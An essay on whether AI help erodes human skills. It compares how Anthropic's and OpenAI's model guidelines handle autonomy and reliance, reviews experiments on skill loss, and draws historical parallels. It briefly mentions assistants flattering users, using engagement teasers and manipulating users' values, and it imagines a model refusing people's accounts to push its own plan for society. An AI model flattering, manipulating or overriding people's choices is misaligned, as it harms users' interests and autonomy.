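Later in the constitution, Anthropic discusses epistemic autonomy, people's ability to think and reach conclusions for themselves. It compares relying on AI for information with relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. Anthropic says this can be healthy even for people who can't check the answers, if the source is reliable and their trust would change if it stopped being reliable. That condition is hard for Marta to meet because she can no longer tell whether her tax return is correct.

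### Helping people reflect without deciding for them

OpenAI organises its specification around a chain of command, which in the October 2025 version ranked instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody could override the instructions at the top, called "root". OpenAI's other rules ranked next, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. Guidelines ranked last, and a model could drop them whenever the context suggested that the user wouldn't want them. OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level, partly to avoid paternalism. It described the assistant as a tool and aimed to maximise users' autonomy, by which it mainly meant their freedom to use the tool as they liked.

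The 2026 revision gives more attention to whether people can manage on their own. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that OpenAI had reorganised the document around five underlying values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Acting for yourself is close to what competence means here, so this value could be a reason for a model to leave Marta some of the work. But OpenAI added its guidance on supporting agency as defaults, so a user can still ask for just the report.

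*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides" what people "really" want undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. OpenAI says the model should instead consider how the person might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. For example, it can tell someone who is about to send an angry email that they may regret it. But it should not act as though they have changed their mind, even if it is confident that they would.

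Berlin would probably have approved, since he objected to rulers who claimed to speak for people's rational selves. In Marta's case, it would mean asking her once whether she would rather write the report herself, and then doing as she says. Claude might well do the same, since Anthropic says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug that way. So the two companies may differ less in what their models do than in how they justify it.

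OpenAI's rules are less accommodating to people who want to limit their own later choices. Suppose someone tells GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, then asks for a lava cake. As thezvi describes the rule, GPT checks with them first. If they say they want the cake despite their earlier instruction, GPT orders it, under the general principle that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person.

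If Marta told GPT in January not to write her reports, she could therefore override that instruction in March by adding half a sentence to her request, which is much easier than writing a report. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, at least by making the commitment a considerable nuisance to undo. OpenAI's rule does have the advantage that nobody gets stuck in an emergency because of something they said months ago. But delaying cancellation, except in emergencies, would keep most of that advantage and give Marta's plan a better chance of working.

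### Three requests

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches differ when, for example, a history student asks for a 1,500-word essay on the causes of the First World War. Under Anthropic's test, Claude has to guess whether she would, on reflection, be glad she hadn't written it herself. She might not be, since people usually take courses to learn something. But she may be a trainee nurse who had to pick one history module and has no further interest in the subject. OpenAI's approach depends less on guessing right, because GPT could mention that she would learn more by drafting the essay herself, offer to help, and write it if she still wanted it to.

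If the student's school supplies the assistant, the school can decide how much it helps her. Both companies let organisations that build products on their models restrict what users can get, so a school could set up a tutor that gives hints but never finished essays. OpenAI gave developers this latitude partly because it trusted that those who restricted users too much would be less competitive. That should reassure people who worry about paternalism, but it also makes the tutor's limits easy to avoid, because the student can get the essay from an ordinary chatbot.

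OpenAI has a separate set of principles for users aged 13 to 17, introduced in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to take part in things like self-harm, sexualised roleplay and dangerous activities, and should encourage teenagers to involve parents and other trusted adults. OpenAI also wants extra care with body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, but does not list schoolwork. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, advised that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with the human contact they need to develop. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be over 18, and expects Claude to adjust if it seems to be talking to a child anyway.

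The second request comes from a professional programmer who wants a script to rename ten thousand files. Both companies would have the model write it. The request is close to Anthropic's example, and in 2025 OpenAI used the choice between giving a detailed explanation and giving runnable code to show why a model needs defaults that users can change. Nobody could reasonably object to one script, but the programmer might ask for two hundred a month, and after five years she might be unable to write any of them. She would have endorsed each handover, just as Marta could agree to lose twenty skills one at a time and be appalled at losing all of them.

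An assistant with a memory could notice the pattern. The revised Model Spec has a new section on using context and memory, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of its examples. When GPT helps someone compare job offers, it can take into account that they once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. It could likewise tell the programmer that she hasn't written a script herself since March, and ask whether she minds. But the job example is only about doing a task better, and GPT would need a further reason to ask whether she should still be doing part of the task herself.

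The third request is from a widower who talks to his assistant for two hours every night. Neither company wants its assistant to turn him away. Anthropic says Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section on real-world ties, which OpenAI says discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the person sees the assistant as a kind of companion.

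Suppose the widower, after thinking about it for a year, prefers the assistant to people and asks it to stop mentioning his sister. Claude might go along with this because he has reflected on his dependence and endorses it, though Claude would also have to consider his wellbeing. OpenAI's root-level rule applies whether or not he endorses his dependence, so OpenAI has been firmer about emotional dependence than about lost skills. One justification is that the rule governs what the model does and he can still talk to it every night, whereas a rule against writing people's essays would take away something they had asked for.

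The emotional support a user gets from Claude also depends on the product. A company that builds an app on Claude can tell it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, and Anthropic wants Claude to simply follow such an instruction. A user who opens up to an airline's customer service bot may therefore get no support.

Thezvi mainly criticizes the new Model Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email has this weakness as an example of reflection. People often regret such emails by the next morning, so GPT can guess what they would think later. But hardly anyone regrets letting an assistant write one report, and someone who comes to regret handing over a thousand may have already lost the skill of writing them.

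### Whose job it is to notice

Both documents are largely instructions to a model about how to treat the people it interacts with, but a model that treated each of them well might still contribute to enfeeblement.

Anthropic gives Claude some reason to think about society as a whole. It points out that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have a much larger effect than one person doing the same. It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. These concerns are about opinion and judgment, and they don't obviously apply to whether enough people can still run a power station.

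OpenAI deliberately gives its models less responsibility for society. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own initiative. This makes sense because a model that decided the world needed more accountants, and began refusing to do people's accounts, would be imposing its own plan for society on people who had never agreed to it. But it also means that someone else has to look out for the population.

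OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. This commitment covers a government that wants to manipulate voters, but not programmers who become dependent on AI by asking it for scripts, because nobody is using AI to enfeeble them.

AI companies are in a better position than any model to detect growing dependence. A company's records could show, for example, that programmers ask for explanations half as often as they did two years ago, which a model couldn't learn from a single conversation. The company could publish such figures without changing how its models treat anyone, and governments or universities could then decide whether to act on them.

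Thezvi is also unhappy that OpenAI cut back its sections on loving humanity and being curious when it retired most of its style guidance. He doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style, and he would have given it more authority in the document. It is hard to know how this would affect enfeeblement, since a model that loved humanity could still treat writing everyone's reports for them as the kindest thing to do.

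### How the models behave

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The most relevant independent test is *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating people's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. The researchers used AI models to write messages from imaginary users and grade the replies, so they could run far more tests than people could have graded.

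HumanAgencyBench found low to moderate support for human agency in AI assistants, with large differences between developers and between the six behaviours it tested. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of people's values. More capable models were not consistently better, which counts against the hope that greater capability alone will lead assistants to protect people's agency.

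The benchmark is limited as evidence about enfeeblement because its users are imaginary, so it tests how assistants reply and not what happens to people who use them for years. A high score for encouraging learning isn't always good either, since by Anthropic's own standard a programmer who only wants a script should get one without a lesson. The results are also out of date. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT by the end of February 2026.

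In March 2026 OpenAI changed one of its models to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which presumably tempt people to keep the conversation going. On the day it published the new Model Spec, it also made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. In both cases, OpenAI noticed a habit that didn't serve users well and corrected it. Teasers and flattery are easy to notice because they appear in the replies, but a model might slowly make people worse at their jobs without writing anything objectionable.

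Another update shows how directly users' immediate preferences can shape a product. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long one of its models thinks before answering because it had found that users preferred faster responses. That is a sensible reason to make a chatbot faster, but if a company used the same reasoning to choose between lessons and finished reports, it would give Marta the finished report instead of the lesson.

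### What reliance is worth

Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that Claude is central to the company's commercial success, which is central to its mission. It also says it doesn't want Claude to be like media that people use compulsively. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because their lives are better for it.

How far these aims conflict depends partly on how people pay. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay by the amount of text. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the price starts at $1 per million input tokens (roughly, word fragments), according to Releasebot. Under this kind of pricing, a company earns more when people delegate more. Under a flat monthly subscription, someone who chats for hours costs more to serve but pays no extra, so the most profitable subscriber is one who uses the assistant very little and never cancels.

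Someone who could easily write her own reports might cancel her subscription when money is tight, but someone who has forgotten how will keep paying, even if she uses the assistant only twice a month. A company can therefore profit from enfeeblement without making its product addictive or even especially engaging. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it wants this, and Anthropic asks Claude not to foster reliance that isn't in people's interest. But if Claude followed that instruction well enough to keep Marta in practice at writing reports, she would find it easier to cancel.

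## What experiments show about skill loss from AI help

The case for enfeeblement assumes that people get worse at tasks an AI does for them. In the last few years, researchers have tested this by having people work with AI and then without it. People who let the AI do the task usually do worse afterwards than people who never had it. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the kind of help. It is also hard to tell how long the loss lasts, because most researchers tested people straight after taking the AI away.

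### Learners who could ask for the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised on a set of problems and then sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

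Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A third group of classes had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but came with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer. The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random, so the researchers could compare whole classes fairly. After adjusting for things like earlier grades, they estimated these average scores:

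| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with GPT Base did much better than the comparison classes in practice but scored about a sixth lower on the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the comparison classes in practice but about the same on the exam, so they apparently learned nothing extra from their more successful practice.

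The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, argues that wrong answers were not the main problem. GPT Base did not do significantly more harm on exam questions when it tended to make logical errors on the practice versions. On problems that GPT Base always got right, which is as close as the trial comes to a perfectly reliable assistant, the estimated loss in the same analysis is 3.5 points out of 100, with a margin of error of about 5 points. So the trial alone can't show that a chatbot that never made mistakes would have harmed anyone.

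Other researchers have since used more accurate assistants. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), who did the work at Anthropic, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several processes at once. Half of them had an assistant that could write correct code for the whole exercise. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%.

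The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, in one case 11 minutes. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no obvious interest in reaching this result. But the sample was small, the quiz came immediately after the tasks, and the researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which doesn't encourage learning.

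The programmers had never known Trio, so their low scores reflect a failure to learn it. The same is mostly true of the Turkish pupils, who were still learning the mathematics. These trials are therefore better evidence about people who never acquire a skill, like Marta's son, than about people who lose one, like Marta.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The main evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One purpose is to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

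In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations unaided. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after.

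That is a loss of a fifth in a skill that prevents cancer, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changes it. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. That could mean that the best doctors had the most skill to lose, or that those centres had had an unusually good autumn and then returned to their normal rates.

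One result does not fit the deskilling explanation well. After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it beforehand. If the AI helps at all, the simplest explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were busier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overstated how much AI helps, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials may already have been getting worse.

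A longer Japanese study found evidence against skill loss. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 examinations over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve on the examinations they did without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal.

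This study is only partly reassuring. The doctors who started with low detection rates had the most to learn, but their rates when working without AI did not improve significantly over those three years. They might not have improved even if they had never used AI, and this study wasn't randomised either. But if AI did stop them from improving, a study that looked only for falling scores would have missed it.

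### Losing a skill or losing patience

Three months seems a very short time for someone to lose the results of 28 years' practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a machine's support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They don't claim that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. If they are right, the doctors may have lost the habit of looking carefully, and could perhaps recover it much faster than they had learned to recognise adenomas.

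Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured effort directly in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, people worked on fractions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers had given the AI the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

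The last column below is the share of problems people solved divided by the share they didn't skip, which shows roughly how well they did on the problems they tried.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group and comparison | Skipped, AI group and comparison | Solved when they tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | 71% and 83% |
| 2. Fractions | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | 79% and 83% |
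| 3. Reading | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | 83% and 90% |

In each experiment the AI group skipped more problems, though the difference in the second could easily be chance. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The AI group also did worse on the problems they attempted, though some may have been trying less hard without giving up.

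The first experiment exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed people who were bad at fractions from the comparison group but not from the AI group, where they could copy the answers. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everybody took before getting any help, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

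Liu and colleagues think that getting an answer in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task ought to take, so that doing it themselves feels harder. In the worked example, an evening of practice cost Marta 2 units of effort for a later benefit of 3. If living with a fast assistant makes the same evening feel like 3 units, practice planned in advance is worth

$$0.5 \times (-3 + 3) = 0$$

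and she no longer has a reason to plan it, even if the benefit hasn't changed. A simpler explanation is that people were annoyed at losing the AI halfway through a dull exercise for which they got about three dollars however they did. Annoyance would wear off by the next day. Nobody knows whether the effect does, because the researchers tested people immediately and never again.

Other researchers report more lasting damage. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues attracted more attention the same year with *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt" in people who write essays with AI. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples, in which a few unusually able or bored people can shift the average. The study is therefore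 weak evidence about how writing essays with AI affects people in general, or how long any cognitive debt would last.

### Why the kind of help matters

In the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. Shen and Tamkin found a similar division in recordings of the programmers at work. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, and those who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39%.

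But people chose how to use the AI, so some of these differences may come from the people rather than the help. The best evidence comes from 37 people in the fractions experiment who had the AI but said they hadn't used it. They solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than people who had never had it. Neither group had any AI help, so those who ignored the AI were presumably more able or more determined to begin with, even though all the groups had scored about the same on the first test. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less determined to begin with.

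*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI on request, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse at the end, and people used the help more when it was cheaper. The price finding is useful because AI help has been getting cheaper for years. Shen and Tamkin accidentally found something similar. In their first pilot, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a stricter warning.

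In the Turkish trial, the researchers decided which classes got which chatbot, so the pupils' own habits can't explain why GPT Tutor did less harm than GPT Base.

In some trials, AI tutors have raised learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help. The human tutors' hints did slightly less well than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance. Outperforming no help is easier than outperforming the textbooks and notes that the comparison classes had in Turkey. Greg Kestin and colleagues used a harder comparison and reported in 2025 that physics students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class.

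Go shows what can happen when experts who badly want to improve get access to a superhuman program. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that human players had made better moves since such programs appeared. But players can't consult a program during a tournament game. It can help them win only by teaching them beforehand, so they have a strong reason to learn from it. Most work has no such rule, and a boss may not care whether an employee or an AI wrote a report, as long as it is good.

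Competitive programmers can practise and compete from home on the website Codeforces, where nobody enforces a ban on AI, but the most prestigious contests don't allow it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and looked in their practice records for a pattern associated with AI use. Users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, except those who had reached the elite contests. Among recent users who had reached the biggest university contest, those who had moved furthest towards the pattern did better than the others when working without AI.

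The study's interpretation is that a contest without AI selects people who have used AI to practise more effectively and excludes those who have used it to avoid practising. The result therefore doesn't mean that AI makes talented people better and everyone else worse. But it suggests that a society could keep its best programmers while the average one declined, provided it kept holding contests that nobody could win with a chatbot.

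### People who want to learn and people who don't

Russell replied to the enfeeblement worry that an aligned AI would hold back where people wanted, on reflection, to stay capable. The Turkish trial shows that this is technically possible for people who want to learn. A few paragraphs of instructions were enough to stop GPT-4, a much less capable model than today's, from undermining the pupils' learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly concludes that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if the design forbids the AI from supplying answers.

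Teachers and researchers chose which assistant the pupils used, and a member of staff made sure they didn't open other websites, so the trial doesn't show that pupils would have chosen GPT Tutor over GPT Base. They might not have known which to choose. In surveys after the sessions, pupils who had used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. An assistant that relied on pupils' opinions would have had no reason to stop giving them answers. The programmers were better judges, since those who had worked without AI correctly said they had learned more.

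An assistant that serves reflective preferences would therefore sometimes have to tell people things they hadn't noticed about themselves. It could give Marta a short test every few months and show her the result.

These experiments provide little evidence about people who don't want to learn. The adults doing fractions for a flat fee may not have cared about getting better at them. If they just wanted the answers and the money, the AI gave them what they wanted, probably even on reflection. Liu and colleagues object that fractions prepare people for algebra. That is a good reason for a child to practise them, but a weak one for a forty-year-old who finished with algebra long ago. If an adult knows that she will get worse at fractions and doesn't mind, a loss of 6 points is no evidence against her choice.

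The experiments can't settle the dispute about enfeeblement, because it depends largely on how many people want to keep which skills, and the researchers didn't ask participants about that.

### From a short experiment to a population

Enfeeblement happens to a population over decades, and no experiment has come close to that scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure whether people are gaining skills, but only in small groups, while AI companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people but don't show what they can do without AI. It says that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

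To apply these results outside experiments, researchers need to know how people use AI when they aren't being studied. According to FutureEd, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers. That is worrying if those students lose as much as the Turkish pupils did, but one exam after an hour of practice is a poor guide to what somebody knows at the end of a degree.

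*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that pools earlier studies, found that AI's effect on students' results did not vary significantly with how long they used it or which version of ChatGPT they had. The effects might not build up over time, or the studies might have been too few or too short to show a difference.

A more conclusive study would run for several years. At the start, researchers could ask people which skills they wanted to keep, then randomly assign them to an assistant that does whatever they ask or to one that also tries to protect those skills. They would test everyone without AI every six months. On some tests they would pay well for correct answers, because the money should improve scores much more for people who have only lost patience than for people who have lost the skill.

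They should also measure how long people take to relearn what they have lost. Psychologists have long used a measure called savings:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{time to learn at first} - \text{time to relearn}}{\text{time to learn at first}}$$

Suppose Marta needed 100 hours to learn bookkeeping at twenty-five, and at fifty can't do it at all. If she gets back to her old standard in 20 hours, her savings are 80%, and most of what she learned was still there. If she needs 90 hours, her savings are only 10%, and she is hardly better off than a beginner. She would get the same score on an unaided test in both cases, but the claim that enfeeblement is hard to reverse is far more plausible in the second.

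Some volunteers in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI despite being told not to, which suggests that it would be hard to include a group that used none. If a third of that group secretly used AI for as long as everyone else, a real loss of 12 points would look like a loss of 8. Researchers could instead pay people to give up AI for one month every year and test them at the end of that month. They could then show each person how much skill she had lost and ask which of the two assistants she wanted for the next year.

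## What happened to people who were provided for without effort

Nobody has yet spent a whole life with a capable AI assistant, but for centuries some families have had other people do nearly everything for them, including keeping their accounts and cooking their meals. A few states have also paid an entire class of people from birth. Writers who fear enfeeblement can point to idle heirs, while others can point to Charles Darwin, who never needed a salary. We can't learn much from either example until we know which abilities people lost, and whether they lost them because someone provided for them.

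### Aristocrats who trained anyway

The citizens of ancient Sparta lived off land that helots, an enslaved population, farmed for them, and custom kept them out of the crafts. Few of them were probably good at ploughing or making shoes. But boys began brutal state-run training at seven, and for about two centuries other Greeks regarded Spartan infantry as the best. Noble families in medieval Europe sent their sons to other households at around the same age to learn to ride and fight. In imperial China, rich families paid for years of tutoring because sons could inherit land but usually not the degree they needed for high office.

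These people either lost the skills of feeding and clothing themselves or never had them. They stayed good at war or administration because they still had to fight enemies or pass examinations, which fits Russell's view that people learn because they have to. This is little reassurance about AI, because AI could take over war and administration too.

Gentlemen scholars are a harder case for Russell. Robert Boyle, a son of one of the richest men in Ireland, chose to spend his life on chemistry. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he stopped making any great effort to learn medicine once he became convinced his father would leave him enough to live on comfortably. The prospect of an inheritance did keep Darwin from learning a skill, but the money later supported the decades of work behind *On the Origin of Species*. Still, thousands of gentlemen with the same money spent their days on sport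 and have been forgotten, so Darwin's case doesn't show how an average heir turns out.

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that leisured people learn difficult things to show that they don't need to work. Showing this gives a rich man status, but other people see only a small part of his leisure, so he needs evidence of how he spent the rest. Latin, Greek and a knowledge of racehorses are good evidence because they take years to acquire and seldom bring in any money. Veblen even thought that English spelling served this purpose, because it is cumbersome and takes so long to learn.

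If Veblen is right, these accomplishments were already useless, so AI won't destroy them by making them useless. Someone who can recite Homer from memory might even become more impressive once nobody needs to remember anything, but only if her audience knows that she learned it and isn't repeating what she hears through an earpiece. Seeking status is also no more likely than pursuing hobbies to teach people how to run a sewage works.

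### The Qing bannermen

In 1644 the Manchus, a people from beyond China's north-eastern frontier, took Beijing and established the Qing dynasty there. Their soldiers and the soldiers' families belonged to hereditary units called the Eight Banners. Qiu, who has studied inventories of property the state confiscated from the banner elite, writes that bannermen drew monthly salaries, had priority for government posts and easier quotas in the civil service examinations, and could count on support for their families if they died in service.

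Over the next two centuries most of them stopped speaking Manchu, and one emperor after another complained that they could no longer ride or shoot properly. According to a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, after a series of defeats in the mid-nineteenth century the court ordered a Chinese official, Zeng Guofan, to build an emergency army out of local militias.

So the bannermen became less competent in the skills that the stipends were supposed to pay for. But the stipends may not have caused the decline. Bannermen never made up more than 3% of the population, and small minorities often lose their language within a few generations even when no one pays them. The Sibe, a banner people whom the dynasty posted to the far west, still have speakers of a language very close to Manchu. They lived far from most Chinese speakers and largely grew their own food, so their history is consistent with either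 explanation.

A soldier in a quiet garrison also has little reason to practise. *Qing Military Institutions and Their Effects on Government, Economy, and Society* mentions a long peace in the dynasty's heartland throughout the eighteenth century. On the frontiers, where wars continued, banner troops remained the elite force. Lumen Learning blames the banners' decline on the decision to turn them into a professional army. This is surprising because other countries have usually made their armies professional to improve them.

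The state also barred ordinary bannermen from most other work, and the number of paid posts didn't keep up with the number of families. By the nineteenth century many bannermen were poor and waiting for a vacancy. They were losing their grandfathers' skills, and the rules kept them from learning a trade instead, which is a different problem from having everything done for them.

The decline is also easy to exaggerate. The historian Mark Elliott begins *The Manchu Way* by asking how so few Manchus held power for nearly 300 years over a vastly larger population. In *Bannerman and Townsman*, he describes how the commander of the Zhenjiang garrison terrorised the townspeople in 1842 while hunting for traitors. When the British attacked, the bannermen there fought so hard that the British suffered some of their heaviest losses of the war.

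Bannermen gained some abilities too. They developed their own kind of sung storytelling, and Cao Xueqin, whose family belonged to the banners, wrote *Dream of the Red Chamber*, which many readers consider the greatest Chinese novel. According to Qiu, Manchus made up 57% of the governors-general and nearly half of the provincial governors. Their privileges explain much of that, but the dynasty probably would not have lasted until 1912 if its governors had been incompetent.

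### States that live on oil

In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State*, which made its title a standard term for countries such as Kuwait. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield, rather than from making something. Beblawi defined a rentier state as one that lives mainly on rents paid to its government from abroad, with only a small part of the population doing the work that generates them. He thought this produced a "rentier mentality", in which people come to attribute income to luck or position rather than effort. Luciani was more interested in how a state behaves when it doesn't need to tax its citizens, which affects their political leverage more than their competence.

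The Gulf states seem to support Beblawi's argument. In Kuwait and Qatar, roughly four-fifths of employed citizens work for the state, and foreigners do most private-sector work. In the 2019 round of TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren, pupils aged about ten averaged 383 in mathematics in Kuwait and 398 in Saudi Arabia. Pupils in Armenia, a much poorer country, averaged 498.

But oil wealth by itself doesn't seem to have made people in the Gulf less capable. Most adults there couldn't read before the oil money came, and almost all young people can now. Although Kuwaitis are badly educated compared with people in other rich countries, they are much better educated than their great-grandparents were.

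Girls in the Gulf outscore boys at school by some of the widest margins in the world, although they grow up in the same homes on the same oil money. A common explanation is that young men could long count on a job in the army, the police or a ministry without doing well at school, while women had fewer such openings and so had more use for good marks. If that is right, the harm comes from handing out oil money as undemanding jobs, and a government that sent everyone a cheque and hired on merit might have had better results.

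Economists also disagree about whether natural resources reduce education. Thorvaldur Gylfason reported in 2001 that countries rich in resources tend to send fewer children to school. Jean-Philippe Stijns measured resource wealth differently a few years later and found that it went along with more education. Norway is a counterexample to any simple rule. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) cites a study by Løken of the Norwegian oil boom of the 1970s and 1980s, which affected only a few regions. She used the boom to test whether raising parents' incomes makes their children better educated, and found no effect in either direction. Norway already had good schools and a competent civil service when it found oil, and this probably mattered more than the oil.

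### What the Poor Law commissioners thought they saw

People have worried about the effects of poor relief for at least as long as they have worried about the effects of inheritance. From 1795, magistrates in parts of southern England topped up labourers' wages according to the price of bread and the size of the family. In 1834 a royal commission reported that such allowances had ruined the character of the rural poor. It said that labourers had become idle and careless because they would get the same income however they worked, and that farmers could pay them less because the parish made up the difference. Parliament accepted this account and restricted relief for the able-bodied. Officials tried to make life in the workhouse worse than that of the poorest labourer who supported himself.

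The commissioners sent questionnaires to parishes all over the country but relied mostly on striking anecdotes. In the 1960s the economist Mark Blaug re-examined the replies and concluded that the commissioners had largely reversed cause and effect, and that parishes paid allowances because wages were already low and grain farms had little work in winter. The economic historian George Boyer later agreed that seasonal unemployment explained much of the system, but he also found that allowances for children raised the birth rate.

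Relief was barely enough to live on, so the English poor are a weak guide to a world of plenty. The episode is more useful as a warning that observers can misjudge the people they describe. Farmers and clergymen who paid for relief, or saw their neighbours pay, thought men with no work in January were lazy. A visitor to a town full of contented AI users may be just as quick to think them enfeebled.

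### Heirs and lottery winners

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie made the same complaint about the rich in an 1891 essay, claiming that a parent who leaves enormous wealth to his son "generally deadens the talents and energies of the son". A century later, *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) tested part of this claim by comparing Americans' tax returns from before and after they inherited.

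IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply* reports that 18.2% of single workers who inherited at least $150,000 (in 1982 dollars) had left the labour force two or three years later, compared with 4.6% of those who inherited $25,000 or less. A large inheritance therefore made people about four times as likely to stop working, but more than four-fifths of them carried on. Those who kept working hardly reduced their hours. In another set of American data, men who inherited $125,000 (in 2013 dollars) worked only about 14 fewer hours per year.

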